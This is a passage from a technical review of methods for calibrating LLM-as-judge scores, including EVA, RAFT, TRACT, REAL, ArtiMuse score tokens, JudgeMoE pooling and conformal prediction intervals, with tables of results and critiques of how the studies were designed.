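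The squared error also constrains only the average, so an accurate expected score doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities for the individual scores. An expected score of 3.6 can come from 60% on 4 and 40% on 3, or from 87% on 4 and 13% on 1. If the rounded label is 4, the ordinary loss is lower for the second distribution, although a 1 is much less plausible than a 3.

#### Results

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with this loss and compared it with four alternatives. One was a value head, an added layer that outputs a score directly from the model's internal state, without a critique.

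| Judge | Squared error, logic | Squared error, fit with proof | Pearson correlation | Correct ranking of pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, no training | 0.842 | 1.154 | 0.612 | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no training | 1.250 | 1.680 | 0.450 | 58.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Value head | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| EVA | 0.334 | 0.368 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

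EVA had the best correlation and ranking, and the value head had slightly lower squared errors. Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen model came from ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison between EVA and ordinary fine-tuning changes both the training loss and how the score is read from the model. Ji and colleagues used the whole number in the output for the ordinary model but the expected score for EVA. Rounding alone adds about 0.08 to the squared error when labels are spread evenly between whole numbers, which is roughly half of the difference between the two judges. Using the expected score for both models would have isolated the effect of the new loss.

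#### Why the correction may not transfer

The squared error doesn't distinguish a number prior from other sources of error, so training could lower the logit of the token 4 in general, or only after critiques like those in the training data.

Learning a correction from human scores can also create a new prior. Under squared error, the best prediction for texts that a judge can't tell apart is their average label. If the judge can't distinguish the texts at all, it should give each one the training average. If that average is 3.8 and the correct scores for a new batch average 2.5, the judge's scores will be 1.3 points too high on average, even though training worked perfectly.

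Ji and colleagues warn that the scores are calibrated only to the distribution of the expert labels. They tested the judge only on held-out Lean problems, using the same score range. Asato and colleagues found that some models' random-number preferences changed with the range, so a correction learned on a 1–5 scale may not work for a 0–4 scale.

### Regression-aware fine-tuning

The idea behind EVA appeared earlier in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024), which argued that the usual way of decoding an answer is a poor choice when the metric is squared error, because the best answer is then the expected value. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) applied this to training in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*. Their method, RAFT, minimises the squared difference between the label and the expected value.

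EVA rescales the score probabilities to add up to 1, but RAFT doesn't, and *RELISH* (2026) also leaves them unscaled when it uses RAFT as a baseline. A model trained with RAFT could therefore lower an expected score that is too high by moving probability from the scores to words or punctuation. Adding the ordinary loss discourages this.

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, extended RAFT to judges that explain their scores. They used about 100,000 examples from Feedback Collection, in which GPT-4 had written the responses, the explanations and the scores. The training has two stages:

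1. Fine-tune the model on GPT-4's explanations and scores, using the ordinary loss plus the squared error.
2. Have this model write its own explanations, discard its scores, and pair the explanations with GPT-4's scores. Then fine-tune the original model again on the new pairs.

The second stage is needed because the judge won't have GPT-4's explanations when it scores new texts. After the first stage, the judge's typical error on the training data was 0.12 points when it used GPT-4's explanations but 0.63 when it used its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the explanations used in training or newly written ones.

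The table gives Pearson correlations for Mistral-7B. Feedback Bench is the official test set for the training data, but its instructions and rubrics differ from those used in training. The other three sets are less similar to the training data.

| Training | Score used | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary loss, GPT-4's explanations | Written | 0.872 | 0.413 | 0.463 | 0.480 | 0.557 |
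| Ordinary loss, own explanations | Written | 0.873 | 0.358 | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.521 |
| Ordinary loss, own explanations | Expected | 0.919 | 0.468 | 0.562 | 0.517 | 0.617 |
| TRACT | Expected | 0.931 | 0.518 | 0.593 | 0.555 | 0.650 |
| RAFT, no explanations | Expected | 0.932 | 0.509 | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.623 |

The second and third rows provide the comparison missing from the EVA study. With the same training, reading the expected score instead of the written one raised the average correlation by 0.096. Adding the squared error to the training raised it by only another 0.033.

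The labels limit what this training can correct. If GPT-4 favours certain numbers, the squared error trains the judge to favour them too.

#### Reinforcement learning and transfer

*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed explanations. The judge writes 16 explanations for each text, and training favours those that lead to an expected score close to the label. The update also adjusts the score probabilities directly.

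Rewarding only the written score worked less well. Explanations that lead to a 5 get the same reward whether the model gave the 5 a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. With Mistral-7B, a reward based on the squared error of the written score raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.632, this study's figure for TRACT, to only 0.634, while REAL reached 0.679.

Most of REAL's gain probably comes from training the judge to write better explanations rather than from correcting its number priors. When Zhang and colleagues removed the direct adjustment of the score probabilities, the correlation was still 0.673. However, the same weights produce both the explanation and the score, so training on explanations may also have changed the number priors.

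The results for Qwen3-32B show what can happen when the task changes. These are Spearman correlations, all using the expected score:

| Judge | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.708 | 0.604 | 0.574 | 0.468 |
| RAFT | 0.865 | 0.529 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| REAL | 0.917 | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

RAFT greatly improved the judge on the test set that matches its training data but made it worse on FLASK and Vicuna Bench. REAL recovered most of the loss on FLASK but did not reach the original model's correlation. A developer who fine-tunes a judge for one task should keep the original model for other tasks, or at least compare the two on new texts.

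Zhang and colleagues prove that the prediction with the lowest squared error also has the highest Pearson correlation, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee small errors. They report that Mistral-7B's average absolute error fell from 0.81 points with TRACT to 0.70 with REAL. They warn that biased labels would pull the judge towards the wrong scores.

### Special score tokens

A developer can also replace number tokens with letter tokens. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ArtiMuse*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to rate the beauty of images from 0 to 100. Each score has its own two-letter token from the existing vocabulary, from "aa" for 0 to "ey" for 100, which avoids the problem of scores that share a first digit. Training uses the ordinary loss, and the final rating is the expected score over all 101 tokens.

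The researchers compared several sets of tokens on two datasets: AVA, with about 255,000 photographs, and their own ArtiMuse-10K, with 10,000 images scored by experts. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores:

| Score tokens | AVA | ArtiMuse-10K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five words, from "bad" to "excellent" | 0.820 | 0.571 |
| 25 new tokens | 0.803 | 0.045 |
| 100 new tokens | 0.824 | 0.029 |
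| 500 new tokens | 0.821 | 0.006 |
| 25 existing letters | 0.823 | 0.006 |
| 50 existing letters | 0.825 | 0.612 |
| 100 existing characters, including digits | 0.826 | 0.582 |
| 100 existing two-letter tokens | 0.827 | 0.614 |

On AVA, the choice of labels hardly mattered. The model reached 0.820 even when scores were written as ordinary numbers. With that much data, it can apparently learn almost any set of labels.

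On the smaller dataset, every set of new tokens failed. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned nothing about them in pretraining. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 25 existing letters failed too, while a set of 50 that included the same letters worked well. Unstable training is another possibility, and repeating the runs would help check this.

A model that scores with two-letter tokens can't favor the digit 7, but it could favor some of those tokens over others. Some are common words, such as "an" for 13 and "do" for 65. Cao and colleagues didn't measure the tokens' probabilities before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tokens had a weaker prior than digits.

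The learned scores also transferred poorly to other datasets. On ArtiMuse-10K, a model trained on AVA had a correlation of 0.395, compared with 0.614 for one trained on ArtiMuse-10K itself. On PARA, another photograph collection, the AVA-trained model had a correlation of 0.697, compared with 0.936 for one trained on PARA. People rate beauty by different standards in each dataset, which may explain much of the difference.

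### Pooling several judges

JudgeMoE, by Liu and colleagues, leaves its six judges unchanged and learns how much weight to give each of them. A small network, the gate, reads the judges' score distributions for a text and assigns each judge $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The method then multiplies the distributions:

$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{j=1}^{6}p_j(y\mid x)^{\alpha_j(x)/T}$$

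The final score is the expected score under $q$. Human scores serve as the training labels for the gate.

Whether this removes a number prior depends on how the judges' priors differ. If one judge favours the score 4 by a factor of four, and another with equal weight disfavours it by the same factor, the preferences cancel. If all six judges favour 4 by that factor, no choice of weights helps. The temperature of 0.7 that Liu and colleagues chose increases this shared preference to about 7 to 1, although it also amplifies the effect of the evidence. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, so they made many of the same mistakes, though shared number priors may not be the cause.

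The main test covered ten combinations of dataset and score range. JudgeMoE's average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. The best single judge in each combination and a pool with fixed but unequal weights both averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's advantage over these two was within the margin of error. Across these ten combinations and six more, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by an average of 0.039, and in 12 of the 16 cases.

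Expected scores provided most of the benefit of access to probabilities. A gate that received only whole-number scores reached 0.263. Adding expected scores raised this to 0.367, and adding summaries of the full distribution raised it only to 0.378.

The method failed on some tasks. On translations scored from 1 to 5, its correlation was 0.038. Keeping only the two judges that worked best together on validation data and retraining the gate raised it to 0.165, slightly above the best single judge. On the 1–10 range, COMET, an automatic translation metric, reached 0.433 alone, but adding it to a pool of three judges lowered the pool's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162.

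A developer therefore needs human scores both to train the gate and to decide whether to use it. JudgeMoE's final scores were also closer to the human scores than those of the single judges and fixed pools were, with a calibration error of 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.179 to 0.221. The calibration error measures the final scores, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities of individual numbers became more accurate.

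### Prediction intervals

The last approach doesn't try to correct the score. Kumar and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a range likely to contain the human score. In its simplest form:

1. Collect judge outputs for answers with human scores, and fit a model that predicts the human score from the judge's five score-token log-probabilities.
2. Measure the prediction errors on scored answers and find the size that 90% of them don't exceed.
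3. For each new answer, add this amount to the prediction and subtract it to get the interval.

If 90% of the errors are at most 1.2 points, a prediction of 3.0 gives an interval from 1.8 to 4.2. Kumar and colleagues mostly used a variant in which a small neural network estimates the whole distribution of human scores, so the interval can be wider for some answers than for others.

They tested three vision-language judges on 5,717 answers to questions about images, using half of the data for calibration. The intervals contained the human score about 90% of the time, but they ruled out very little, because their average width was between 2.85 and 3.13 points and the scale from 1 to 5 is only 4 points wide.

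A fixed number prior probably isn't the main reason the intervals are wide. It changes the differences between the five log-probabilities by the same amounts for every answer, and a fitted network can learn to undo a constant shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually put almost all its probability on one score, yet it had the narrowest intervals of the three judges. The intervals would stay wide if the judge couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones or if the human scores were unreliable.

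The judges' own scores were strongly compressed. LLaVA-Critic-7B gave an average of 2.73 to answers that people scored 1, and 4.26 to those they scored 5. A bias toward 4 could contribute, but so could poor perception of the images, and the study doesn't separate the two.

#### Can the judges rank but not score?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges can rank answers even when they can't score them reliably. Their main example is questions about charts, where LLaVA-Critic's scores had their highest Pearson correlation, 0.507, but the intervals were 3.08 points wide. On a set of questions about image aesthetics, the correlation was lower, at 0.402, but the intervals were only 2.08 points wide.

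The contrast is real, but a correlation of 0.507 indicates only moderately good ranking. Interval width also depends on how much the human scores vary. If people give nearly every answer a 4, a useless judge can have narrow intervals despite a correlation near zero. When the human scores cover the whole scale, both the correlation and the width can be larger. Correlation and width can therefore diverge without any difference in how well the judge ranks or scores.

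On Polaris, a collection of image captions, the same judge's intervals were 0.68 points wide, and its scores had a correlation of 0.906 with human scores. Polaris averages several people's scores, while the first benchmark has one person's score per answer. The tasks also differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better labels. A larger judge, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, had a correlation of only 0.128 on the captions.

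Combining the log-probabilities of all three judges did not help here. The intervals were 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges added more noise than information.

#### When the task changes

The 90% guarantee holds only if new answers resemble a random sample from the same source as the calibration data. Kumar and colleagues calibrated separately on the two benchmarks and did not test whether a calibration from one works on the other. About 1,700 scored answers were enough to maintain coverage on the first benchmark, but that is still a lot to collect for each new task.

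Coverage can also vary within a task. For answers that people scored 1, the intervals contained the human score only 88.9% of the time, so coverage could fall below the 90% target in a batch with many bad answers. Calibrating separately for easy, medium and hard question types helped with differences between tasks, narrowing the intervals for easy questions from 3.55 to 2.96 points (after adjustment to whole-number scores) and raising coverage on hard questions from 96.7% to 98.2%.
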